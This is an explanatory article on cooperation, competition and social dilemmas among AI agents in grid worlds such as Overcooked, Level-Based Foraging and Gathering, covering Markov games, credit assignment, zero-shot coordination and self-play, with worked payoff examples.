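# Cooperation, Semi-Cooperation and Competition Among AI Agents in Grid Worlds, and What They Show About Safety

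## How a grid world with several agents works

A grid world is a simulated environment divided into cells, in which agents move and act in discrete time steps. An agent is whatever chooses the actions of one figure on the grid. It can be a small neural network, a hand-written rule or a large language model. Researchers place several agents in a grid world, give them food to gather, a river to keep clean or rivals to block, and record whether the agents help each other, compete or do some of both. They use these worlds as testbeds, which are environments for studying or measuring behaviour rather than for doing useful work. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because some failures of AI systems, such as the exhaustion of a shared resource, arise only among several agents.

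### One time step in a small kitchen

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, present CoGrid, an open-source library for building grid worlds with several agents. One of its ready-made worlds adapts the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare onion soup and deliver it. CoGrid's *Grid & Layouts* draws a kitchen of this kind in text characters:

```
CCUCC
O   O
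C   C
C=C@C
```

The letter C marks a counter, U the pot, O a stack of onions, = the plates and @ the delivery point. The remaining six cells are floor for the cooks. The software stores the map as three tables of integers, each with one entry per cell. The first table marks walls, the second gives the type of object in each cell, and the third gives the object's condition, such as how far the soup has cooked. The state of the world consists of these tables and each cook's position, direction and held item.

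Suppose cook 1 stands directly below the pot, facing it and holding an onion. Cook 2 stands one cell to the right, facing the onion stack with empty hands. Each cook receives an observation, here a list of numbers that gives its direction, what it holds, its distance to the nearest onion, plate and delivery point, the number of onions in the pot, the cooking time left and the distance to the other cook. Both then choose an action at the same time. CoGrid's *Actions* lists seven actions: four moves, a combined "pick up or drop", a "toggle" for things like doors, and doing nothing.

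Both cooks choose "pick up or drop". The engine works out that cook 1's onion goes into the pot and cook 2 takes an onion from the stack. If the new onion fills the pot, the cooking timer starts. CoGrid then updates the state, computes the rewards and produces the next observations, and the cycle begins again.

A cook's move succeeds only if the target cell is on the grid, is not a wall and holds nothing solid. The software must also have a rule for when two agents try to enter the same cell at once. *Collision Systems*, from another grid library called POGEMA, describes three: both agents stay where they were, the agent with the higher index number moves, or the two may overlap. The second rule is POGEMA's default, and it gives the same agent every contested cell. A researcher who sees one agent gather more than its neighbour therefore has to check the collision rule before crediting the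 difference to anything the agents learned.

The reward is a number that the designer assigns to an event. McDonald and Gonzalez gave 0.1 for an onion placed in the pot, 0.3 for a plated dish and 1.0 for a delivery. CoGrid computes a separate reward for each agent, but one setting makes a reward common to all of them. In the step above, cook 2 gains from cook 1 filling the pot only if that setting is on.

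### The Markov game

The formal model behind such worlds is the Markov game, in which several agents act in one changing environment, each with its own reward. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, define it, a Markov game has these parts:

- a set of N agents and a set of states S;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents take the joint action **a** = (a₁, a₂, …);
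- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, **a**);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Experiments also need a horizon, the number of steps after which an episode ends.

A policy πᵢ is the rule, learned or written, that maps what agent i observes to what it does, usually as a probability for each action. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over the episode:

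Gᵢ = Rᵢ(s₀, **a**₀) + γ·Rᵢ(s₁, **a**₁) + γ²·Rᵢ(s₂, **a**₂) + …

The discount factor, γ, strongly affects how much a delayed reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. At γ = 0.9, the same reward adds about 0.00003, so the learner has almost no reason to preserve anything that grows back slowly.

Both P and Rᵢ take the joint action as input, so the reward cook 1 gets for an action can depend on what cook 2 does at the same time. The reward functions alone determine how far the agents' interests agree. In a common-payoff game all agents receive the same reward, so their interests coincide. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Semi-cooperation, which the literature calls "mixed-motive", covers settings where interests partly agree and partly conflict, including social dilemmas. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*,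 an overview, describes Level-Based Foraging, a simple grid world where every agent and every food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Two agents may therefore need to cooperate to collect one item and then compete for the next.

Agents often see only part of the state. In one version of Level-Based Foraging, an agent sees the 5 × 5 cells around it. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an 11 × 11 window that reaches nine cells ahead, one behind and five to each side, so an agent that turns around changes what it sees. To represent partial views, the formal model adds an observation function, which specifies what agent i observes in state s. Two states can produce the same observation if they differ only outside the window, and a policy that uses only the current view must treat them alike.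 Agents with a partial view therefore benefit from memory. Agents also often don't know how well the others are doing. In *OpenSocialJax*, no agent ever learns another agent's score.

### Why other learners change the world

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error towards a higher return. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, the learner updates

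Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. For one agent in a world with finitely many states and actions, and under conditions on α, mathematicians have proved that the estimates converge to the correct values.

The proof relies on a transition rule that stays put. Add a second agent, and the rule that the first one faces becomes

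P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s)·P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all actions a₂.

The other agent's policy π₂ is now part of the first agent's environment. Suppose cook 1 has learned to wait by the pot with a plate because cook 2 keeps bringing onions. If cook 2 then learns to wait too, both stand waiting, and cook 1's estimates are out of date even though the kitchen's code hasn't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

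One remedy for non-stationarity is to train a single learner that picks the joint action for all agents, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has seven actions, two agents have 49 combinations and five have 16,807. When the agents' rewards conflict, there is also no single return to maximise. Du and colleagues report an argument that non-stationarity can help under certain conditions, because a growing population keeps pushing each learner to try new behaviour when a lone learner would have settled for mediocre behaviour.

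### Where a policy comes from

The simplest training method is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Performance suffers because the algorithm does not account for the non-stationarity that the other agents create as they learn. The method is still very useful for studying behaviour, because each agent starts from random settings and has not learned from text or by imitating anyone. If an agent ends up sharing food or driving others away, the explanation must lie in the rewards, the rules of the world, the algorithm and the particular history of the agents that learned beside it.

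In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Usually one policy controls all the agents, as in McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen game. In a variant, the agent trains against a frozen earlier copy. For a volleyball game in the same paper, they replaced the frozen copy whenever the learner's average reward against it passed 0.5, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Self-play needs no outside partners, so the agent gets no practice with them. In the kitchen, the trained agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode when it controlled both cooks. In a test with 23 people, teams of one person and the same agent delivered substantially fewer. Behaviour learned in self-play therefore reflects both the rewards and whatever habits happen to work with an identical partner.

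A language model already has something like a policy, so the experimenter's task is to connect it to the grid, which is done through text. The AI Safety Gridworlds are a set of small test environments from 2017. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows one observation from them in three forms: a table of integers for a conventional reinforcement learner, a block of text characters for the language model and a coloured picture for people.

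Guo and colleagues built a fuller setup, in which a program around the model, called the harness, sends it fixed instructions and a new message at every step. The message contains a map drawn in text characters, the legal actions and their immediate effects, the last 15 steps, what the agent has seen others do, and the model's own notes. In one recorded step, an agent run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol stood at row 10, column 7, facing north, with seven polluted river cells, eight clean ones and no apples in view. It could choose from eight numbered actions, including a cleaning beam that would have hit nothing. The model must answer with one structured record containing a short reason, a current goal, at most one edit to its notes and the number of an action. If the answer is invalid, the agent stands still for that step.

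The model's internal parameters do not change during play, so reward can affect it only through text. The instructions state how the agent scores, and each message gives the score so far. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* omits both and gives the model only the grid, its identity and the available actions. What a language model does on a grid therefore depends on its training before the experiment and on how the experimenter describes the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of the description by giving a model the same state of a small two-agent game, Cat & Dog, 100 times and counting its choices. The choices differed substantially when the experimenters varied the meanings attached to the game. Guo and colleagues used this effect deliberately, making one model play both cooperators and defectors by changing a single item in its instructions.

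The set of actions an agent can choose from also matters. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) asked a small model with four billion parameters to play a river-cleaning game one elementary action at a time. In 5,250 answers, it fired the cleaning beam 95.8 percent of the time and did nothing the rest of the time. It never turned, though the beam cleans only what the agent faces. The agents earned zero reward because they kept trying to clean but could not aim, which could be mistaken for unwillingness to contribute if one saw only the reward. Mao and Perrault then offered a menu of larger actions, such as "clean dirt" at a named cell, and let a conventional planner work out the steps. The menu alone left rewards near zero in two of three games. Combined with reinforcement learning that gave each agent its own small set of adjustable parameters,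 it produced competent play in all three. The behavior of such agents comes from language training, which provides the starting point, from rewards, which shape their choices, and from the planner, which controls their movements.

### Why researchers choose grids

Researchers use grid worlds partly because they run fast. On a single graphics card, McDonald and Gonzalez ran 1,024 copies of their kitchen in parallel at 5.6 million steps a second. CoGrid's slower mode, which also runs in a web browser, runs at about 450 steps a second. A billion steps would take nearly 26 days in the slow mode and about three minutes in the fast one, not counting the time needed for learning. Most of this speed advantage is lost when the agents are language models. An episode in the river world of Guo and colleagues has five agents and five trials of up to 400 steps, so it can require up to 10,000 calls to a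 model. They ran three episodes per model in each of their two environments. Results for learners trained from scratch can therefore be based on far more play than results for language models.

Grids also let experimenters change one factor at a time. They can test different agents on the same map with the same hidden rules, or keep the agents and change one reward. Nobody can rerun a week in a live market or a company's network with one incentive changed. But grids are simplified, and McDonald and Gonzalez name physics and continuous movement among the things that grids leave out.

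Researchers can also inspect the agents' behaviour, because the software can log every position and action. This matters most where the score is misleading. In one of their kitchens, Mao and Perrault found a team with a high reward in which one cook did all the work while its partner stood idle. This imbalance could be seen from a count of each cook's actions but not from the shared reward.

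## Cooperation and competition in their pure forms

Agents' interests agree completely in common-payoff games and conflict completely in zero-sum games. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten games for testing AI models that take in pictures and text, defines both by their reward functions. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, R₁(s, **a**) = R₂(s, **a**) = …, for every state s and joint action **a**. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards add up to zero for every state and joint action.

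An agent cooperates in a common-payoff game when it acts to raise the return that all agents share. It competes in a zero-sum game when it acts to raise its own return, which lowers the other side's by the same amount.

In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes, but in a common-payoff game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner can do much worse than it planned for if the partner makes a mistake. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games between an AI agent and a person. In the zero-sum game, the agent takes the branch that gives it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the person plays badly. In the common-payoff game, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the person also chooses well, but the person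 plays badly and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

### Behaviour that is easy to mistake for either

Coordination is the skill of choosing actions that fit together, such as two cooks walking the same way round a narrow kitchen. Agents can lack this skill even when their rewards are identical, and they can have it when their interests conflict, as when two rivals for food lift a heavy item together.

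An agent makes a sacrifice when it lowers its own return to raise another's. This cannot happen in a common-payoff game, because a cook who abandons its own soup to pass its partner a plate receives the same return as the partner. Even with separate rewards, an apparent sacrifice may not lower the agent's return. In PressurePlate, a grid world described in *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, one agent stays behind in each room, standing on a plate that holds the door open while the others walk on. But each agent's reward depends on how close it is to its own plate, so the agent that stays behind is maximizing its own reward.

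Cooperating takes more than avoiding collisions. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) uses a version of Overcooked in which two players who try to enter the same cell both fail to move, so any learner has a reason to keep out of the way. If two cooks can each finish six soups alone and they finish twelve together, they have avoided each other, but neither has made the other more productive. If they finish fifteen, they have found a way of working that neither could manage alone.

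Aggression is an act that damages or disables another agent, while competition is a relation between agents' rewards. Two agents racing for the same apple compete without touching each other. In Pommerman, a contest on an 11 × 11 grid modelled on the video game Bomberman, agents lay bombs to destroy walls and hit opponents, so attacking is part of competing. Harm can also occur without competition, as when a badly trained cook blocks a doorway and hurts its partner and itself equally.

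### Lifting food together

Level-Based Foraging, where agents combine their levels to load heavier items, shows how a small change in the rules moves a game between these categories. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) traces the game to a 2013 paper by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the reward for agent i as

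rᵢ = (item's level × level of agent i) / (sum of all items' levels × sum of the loading agents' levels).

Suppose there is an agent of level 1, an agent of level 2, and three items of levels 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6. The agents must load the level-3 item together, which gives the weaker agent 3·1/(6·3) = 1/6 and the stronger one 1/3. Either agent can load the level-1 item alone for 1/6, so they compete for it. The stronger agent can also load the level-2 item alone and earn 1/3. If the weaker agent joins in, the stronger one earns only 2/9 and the weaker one earns 1/9. The weaker agent has then taken a share of an item its partner could have loaded without it, though an onlooker might call this cooperation because the two load the item together.

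The designers can remove the conflict by setting every item's level to the sum of all the agents' levels, so that no agent can load an item alone. In the example, the agents would then always receive one third and two thirds of the same amount. Because these rewards are not identical, the game does not strictly have a common payoff, but *Shared Experience Actor-Critic* still calls it fully cooperative. The difference doesn't affect the choice of policy, because any plan that is best for one agent is also best for the other.

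### Sharing a kitchen

Overcooked, the soup kitchen used as an example above, has a common payoff in its standard form. In the original research version by Carroll and colleagues, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and every player receives 20 points. The five original kitchens make different demands:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
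- Asymmetric Advantages places one cook nearer the onions and the other nearer the serving point.
- Coordination Ring is a loop in which the cooks must avoid meeting head-on.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure in Asymmetric Advantages. A person stands near a finished soup and is about to fetch a plate for it. The team would do best if the person added an onion to the other pot while the AI agent served the soup. The agent expects the person to follow that plan, so it also goes to fetch a plate, and the two duplicate work even though they share the goal of serving the soup.

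### Who earned the shared reward?

Identical rewards simplify agents' motives but make learning harder. When a soup earns 20 points, both cooks' learning algorithms receive a reward of 20, even if one cook did nothing useful. The credit-assignment problem is working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. Du and colleagues link it to the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent stops contributing because its teammates keep earning the reward.

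Suppose cook 1 is about to serve a soup, and cook 2 can help with the next one or stand idle. The expected team return is 30 if cook 2 helps and 20 if it idles. A simple learner strengthens any action followed by a positive return, so it strengthens idling too, though less than helping. If cook 1's performance varies by far more than 10 points between episodes, cook 2 needs many episodes to detect the benefit of helping. Early in training, idling may even be better, because a clumsy cook who tries to help can block a competent one. Mao and Perrault found a kitchen team with one busy cook, one idle cook and a high score. We would expect this process to produce such a team, although other causes could too.

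One remedy compares what an agent did with what it might have done. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients, or COMA, which Du and colleagues review, holds the other agents' actions fixed and computes

A₂ = Q(s, a₁, a₂) − Σ π₂(a′ | s)·Q(s, a₁, a′), summed over cook 2's possible actions a′.

If cook 2 currently helps half the time, the sum is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. Helping then receives +5 and idling −5, so the learner makes helping more likely and idling less likely. The method depends on a good estimate of Q for joint actions, including some the team has rarely tried.

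Another remedy, the Value Decomposition Network, learns separate values for each agent that add up to the team's value: Q_total = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂). The method scales well to large teams, but it cannot represent tasks in which the value of one agent's action depends on what its partner does.

### Two good conventions that score zero together

Coordination Ring is a simple example of this dependence. Suppose two cooks can each walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and they earn 10 points if they choose the same direction and nothing if they meet head-on.

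| | Cook 2 goes clockwise | Cook 2 goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Cook 1 goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

Value decomposition fails here because the entries cannot all be written as sums Q₁ + Q₂. If they could, the two diagonals would have the same total, since both totals would contain the same four values, but the actual totals are 20 and 0.

The table also shows why a well-trained pair can fail after a change of partners. One training run settles on clockwise and another on anticlockwise, and each pair earns a perfect 10. If the pairs swap partners, both new pairs earn 0. If runs settle on either direction equally often, two cooks from separate runs earn 5 on average. With k equally good conventions, the average is 10/k.

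Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the usual measure, which is the average score of agents that trained together (self-play) minus the average score of agents from separate training runs (cross-play). A large gap indicates that the agents rely on habits they formed with their training partners.

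A small gap does not prove that agents coordinate well. Two cooks who choose directions at random earn an average of 5 whether or not they trained together, so their gap is zero. That average is also the best that other-play can achieve in the table. This training method randomly relabels the equivalent parts of the game for each agent. One cook's "clockwise" may be its partner's "anticlockwise", so no fixed choice of direction earns more than chance. If the cooks can also both pass the onions across a counter for 6 points, those trained by self-play still choose a direction worth 10, while those trained by other-play choose the counter, since a certain 6 beats an average of 5. Strangers trained by other-play would then earn 6 together, compared with an average of 5 at best for strangers trained by self-play.

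In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested a game with no such third option. Two agents can point at cards for seven steps, then must pick the same card out of five. Across 48 training runs, ordinary learners scored perfectly with their own partners and at chance with strangers. Other-play agents scored at chance with both. The team's own method, MATE, extends other-play by showing each agent which objects its partner's neural network is attending to, and by training the agent to direct its own attention towards the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE agents matched cards 87 percent of the time with their own partners and 82 percent with strangers. These strangers were all trained with MATE too and exposed their attention to each other, which a person or an agent of a different design would not do.

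### Swapping partners in the kitchen

An agent may also score poorly in cross-play because a stranger leads it into situations it has never seen, even if their conventions don't clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They trained ten agents independently in each of the five original kitchens and paired every agent with every other. They then trained another ten whose practice episodes began from varied situations, which they collected by repeatedly having all the agents in the group play with one another and saving every tenth state. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself.

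The table gives average scores over 500 episodes.

| Kitchen | Standard training, own partner | Standard training, swapped | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

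In two kitchens, swapping partners makes almost no difference. In Forced Coordination, varied starting states nearly remove a gap of 61 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the trouble in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence for unfamiliar states is strong, but it does not rule out clashing conventions. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain. The saved states also come from play between the same agents that later meet in the test, so they partly reflect those agents' habits, and developers who build agents separately would not have these states.

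Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter more. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and some information reaches only one of them. In the Demo Cook Simple kitchen, one cook sees the recipe and the other must infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. Ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with strangers. In another kitchen, a cook can press a button to reveal the recipe, but doing so loses points. Agents there instead learned private signals that lost no points, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, and varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17.

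A convention can also clash with a person's preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wanted to cook tomato soup. The AI partner had trained with a population of self-play agents, including partly trained versions. But it kept adding onions to the tomatoes, which made the soups worthless.

A cook can also be idle because its partner is unfamiliar, a problem unrelated to credit assignment. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) paired trained cooks with four scripted partners they had never met. A cook that had practised with self-play agents put no onions in the pot and took out soup fewer than two times per episode. With the least compatible of the four partners, its team scored 0. The paper's method trains a cook against partners that a language model first describes in words and then writes as programs. It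 raised this worst-case score to 31, but with a standard deviation of 45 across five runs, so results varied widely between runs.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Agents' scores with familiar partners are high and fairly stable, while their scores with strangers are lower and vary between laboratories. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues measured 257 for ordinary learners with swapped partners, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports 187 for a similar baseline. The self-play scores, 259 and 253, are almost equal. In Coordination Ring, the 2026 paper's baseline falls from 287 with familiar partners to 41 with strangers. Because of such differences, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes pairing agents whose training programs differ in detail, instead of varying only the random numbers that start each run.

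The results of Benintendi and colleagues show the same sensitivity. In Demo Cook Simple, their ordinary learners scored 168 with familiar partners and 104 with strangers, compared with the 36 that Gessler and colleagues reported with strangers. The two teams designed their agents' observations differently. When Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on the agent itself, other-play agents stopped forming some habits tied to fixed positions on the map. MATE had the highest average with strangers, at 132, but the best competing method reached 125 with an uncertainty of about 14, so the lead is not reliable. MATE's advantage was clearer in Level-Based Foraging with forced cooperation, where ordinary learners fell from 0.36 to 0.23 when partners were swapped, while MATE agents went from 0.46 to 0.45.

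Researchers still use the original kitchens for tests with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 participants play with agents from six training methods in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where Gessler and colleagues found the largest gaps.

### Getting better at beating oneself

In a common-payoff game, a policy's score when playing with its own copy gives some indication of its skill. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the two copies' rewards cancel, so their average is zero whatever the policy's skill. Researchers therefore have to measure progress in competition against other opponents.

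Self-play is still a natural way to train for a contest such as Pommerman. The agent plays against a copy of itself, so a beginner faces another beginner and can sometimes win and learn from it. When the agent discovers how to trap its rival with a bomb, the copy acquires the same trick, and the agent must find a defence. The opponent therefore improves at the same pace as the agent. Carroll and colleagues credit this kind of training, often against past versions of the agent, with impressive results against human experts in Go and several video games.

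The same process can cycle. For example, each player in a contest might have a food store at home and be able to gather more food in the middle, raid the rival's store or guard its own. Raiding beats gathering because the gatherer leaves its store unprotected. Guarding beats raiding, and gathering beats guarding because the guard collects nothing. A win scores 1 and a loss −1.

| Row player's score | Rival gathers | Rival raids | Rival guards |
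|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Raid | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guard | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the first policy gathers, a learner training against a frozen copy of it discovers raiding and wins every game. The next learner discovers guarding, and the one after that returns to gathering. Each version beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but the fourth is the same as the first. Every version averages zero against a panel of one gatherer, one raider and one guard. McDonald and Gonzalez's rule for their volleyball game was to replace the frozen copy whenever the learner's average passed 0.5. Under that rule, the replacements here would never end and would look like steady progress.

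Real contests usually combine this circular part with skills that help against every opponent, such as moving without wasted steps. Agents can therefore improve for a long time before they mostly go in circles, and their wins against recent versions of themselves do not show when that happens.

A player can escape the cycle by choosing each strategy one third of the time, which guarantees an average of zero against any rival. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst-case average falls below the best average any policy can guarantee. A player who gathers 50 percent of the time, raids 30 percent and guards 20 percent loses an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per game to a rival who always raids. Training against all past versions instead of only the latest one reduces the problem. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's whole history. Mathematicians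 have proved that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the long-run frequencies of the players' choices approach an unexploitable mixture. Neural networks on a grid only approximate best replies, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Losing to a weak opponent

A strong policy can still be exploitable and lose to a player that almost every other player beats. Suppose self-play trains an agent to gather very well, but only against other gatherers, and the agent leaves its store unprotected. It beats 99 of 100 opponents, all of them gatherers. The last opponent is a slow raider that cannot gather and loses to any agent that guards its store, but the raider empties this agent's store and wins every time.

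This seems to conflict with Carroll and colleagues' point that an opponent's mistakes can only help. Their point holds for a player that knows the right reply in every state. A learned policy is reliable only in states like those it was trained on, and an unfamiliar opponent can lead it into other states. There is evidence of this weakness in Overcooked, although the game is cooperative. When people put plates on several counters, Gessler and colleagues saw trained agents freeze in corners or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they had all the skills needed to continue. Both players lose points when this happens in Overcooked, but in a zero-sum game the opponent would gain from causing it.

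Xu and colleagues tested how well models anticipate a rival in games such as Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the opposite edge. They gave fifteen models 400 Breakthrough positions and asked them to predict the other player's next move. OpenAI's o3 did best, predicting 29.0 percent correctly, compared with 4.2 percent for random guessing. In a separate test, it identified 97.2 percent of the basic elements on the board, so misreading the picture explains little of the difficulty. o3 lost its lead in the video game Pong, where it predicted 25.8 percent of moves, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Averaged over all ten games, including cooperative and mixed-motive ones, the best model scored 31.4 on a scale where random play scores 0 and expert reference play scores 100. These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and predicting a move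 is a narrower task than winning a game.

### Two teams on one grid

Pommerman's team mode, in which two agents play against two others, combines both pure forms. If each agent on the winning team receives +1 and each agent on the losing team receives −1, the four rewards sum to zero, so the game is zero-sum by Xu and colleagues' definition. Du and colleagues class such contests as mixed, because some agents have the same interests and others have opposite ones. Both labels are defensible, because teammates play a common-payoff game with each other and the two teams play a zero-sum game.

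The disagreement has practical consequences, because a team of separate agents is weaker than a single player controlling two bodies. Suppose there are two gates, the defenders can guard only one, and A1 and A2 must attack the same gate to break in. A single controller can toss one coin to choose a gate, send both attackers there and succeed half the time. Without a shared signal, each attacker must toss its own coin. They choose the same gate half the time, and that gate is unguarded in half of those cases, so they succeed only a quarter of the time. If they always attack the same gate so that they arrive together, the defenders can learn the habit and stop every attack.

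Groups can also form without any opponents. In *AssemblyGrid v1*, Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt (2026) use "coalition" for a few robots that join to carry out one step of a production process and then separate. All the robots in the factory work towards the same output. So the existence of a group doesn't show that anyone is competing. Competition depends on the rewards, and a small change to them can create it. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players start receiving a bonus for each goal they score themselves. Every player still wants the team to win, but a player with a poor angle now has a reason to shoot instead of passing.

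## Semi-cooperation, where interests partly conflict

Two agents picking apples in the same orchard both benefit if the trees keep bearing fruit, but each also benefits from picking more than the other. Semi-cooperation is behaviour in mixed-motive settings like this one. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes these as settings where agents have reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

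The related term "coopetition" comes from business strategy. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, trace it to Brandenburger and Nalebuff, whose maxim was "cooperate to grow the pie, compete to split the pie". Coopetition is a narrower term than "mixed motives" because it describes a lasting relationship in which the parties both cooperate and compete throughout, such as Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels. Two agents that meet once on a grid can have mixed motives without such a relationship.

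The label "mixed-motive" covers both mild and serious conflicts: agents may disagree only about which of two good plans to follow, or they may gain almost everything at each other's expense. Much of the research therefore concentrates on social dilemmas, in which agents who each pursue their own interest can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Greed and fear

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four conditions:

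- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- Either T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Suppose R = 10, P = 4, S = 1 and T = 14. These payoffs meet all the conditions, with both greed and fear present, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing a single payoff can turn it into either of the two other classic dilemmas.

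| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 10 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 4 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 14 instead of 10 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 1 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had cooperated.

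Lowering T to 8 removes the greed, because a player who is sure its partner will cooperate now earns more by cooperating (10) than by defecting (8). Defecting still protects a player from receiving only 1 if its partner defects. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 10p + (1 − p) on average and defecting earns 8p + 4(1 − p), so cooperating is better only if p is above 0.6. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters need each other to catch a stag but can each catch smaller game alone. Reassuring each player that the other will cooperate would solve the problem here, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is certain of its partner's cooperation still gains 4 by defecting.

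In Chicken, S is 5, so a player would rather yield to a defector than defect too. Each player's best outcome is to defect while the other yields.

The third condition ensures that constant cooperation is best for the pair. If T were 20 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, T + S would be 21, and two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 10.5 each, more than they would get by always cooperating.

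### Cooperation as a property of policies

Grid worlds have no "cooperate" action, and a step north can be part of a friendly plan or a hostile one, so Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of single moves. They also point out that cooperation on a grid comes in degrees, and that agents can react to what others are starting to do, though they see only part of the world.

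Their formal definition carries the four payoffs over to Markov games. A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies with no member in common, Πᶜ for cooperation and Πᴰ for defection. Take a policy πᶜ from the first set and πᴰ from the second, and let V₁(π, π′) be agent 1's expected return from some starting state when it follows π and agent 2 follows π′. Then

R = V₁(πᶜ, πᶜ), P = V₁(πᴰ, πᴰ), S = V₁(πᶜ, πᴰ), T = V₁(πᴰ, πᶜ).

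The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are starting states for which these four numbers satisfy the conditions above.

An experimenter sorts policies into the two sets by choosing a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, and policies above the upper one count as defecting. Those in between belong to neither set. The experimenter then has policies from the two sets play each other in every combination and averages the returns to estimate a payoff table.

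The result therefore depends on the policies as well as the rules of the world. If the supposed defectors are unskilled, they may earn less than cooperators, and the estimated table will show no greed even though a skilled defector would profit.

### Gathering

In Gathering, one of two grid worlds built by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

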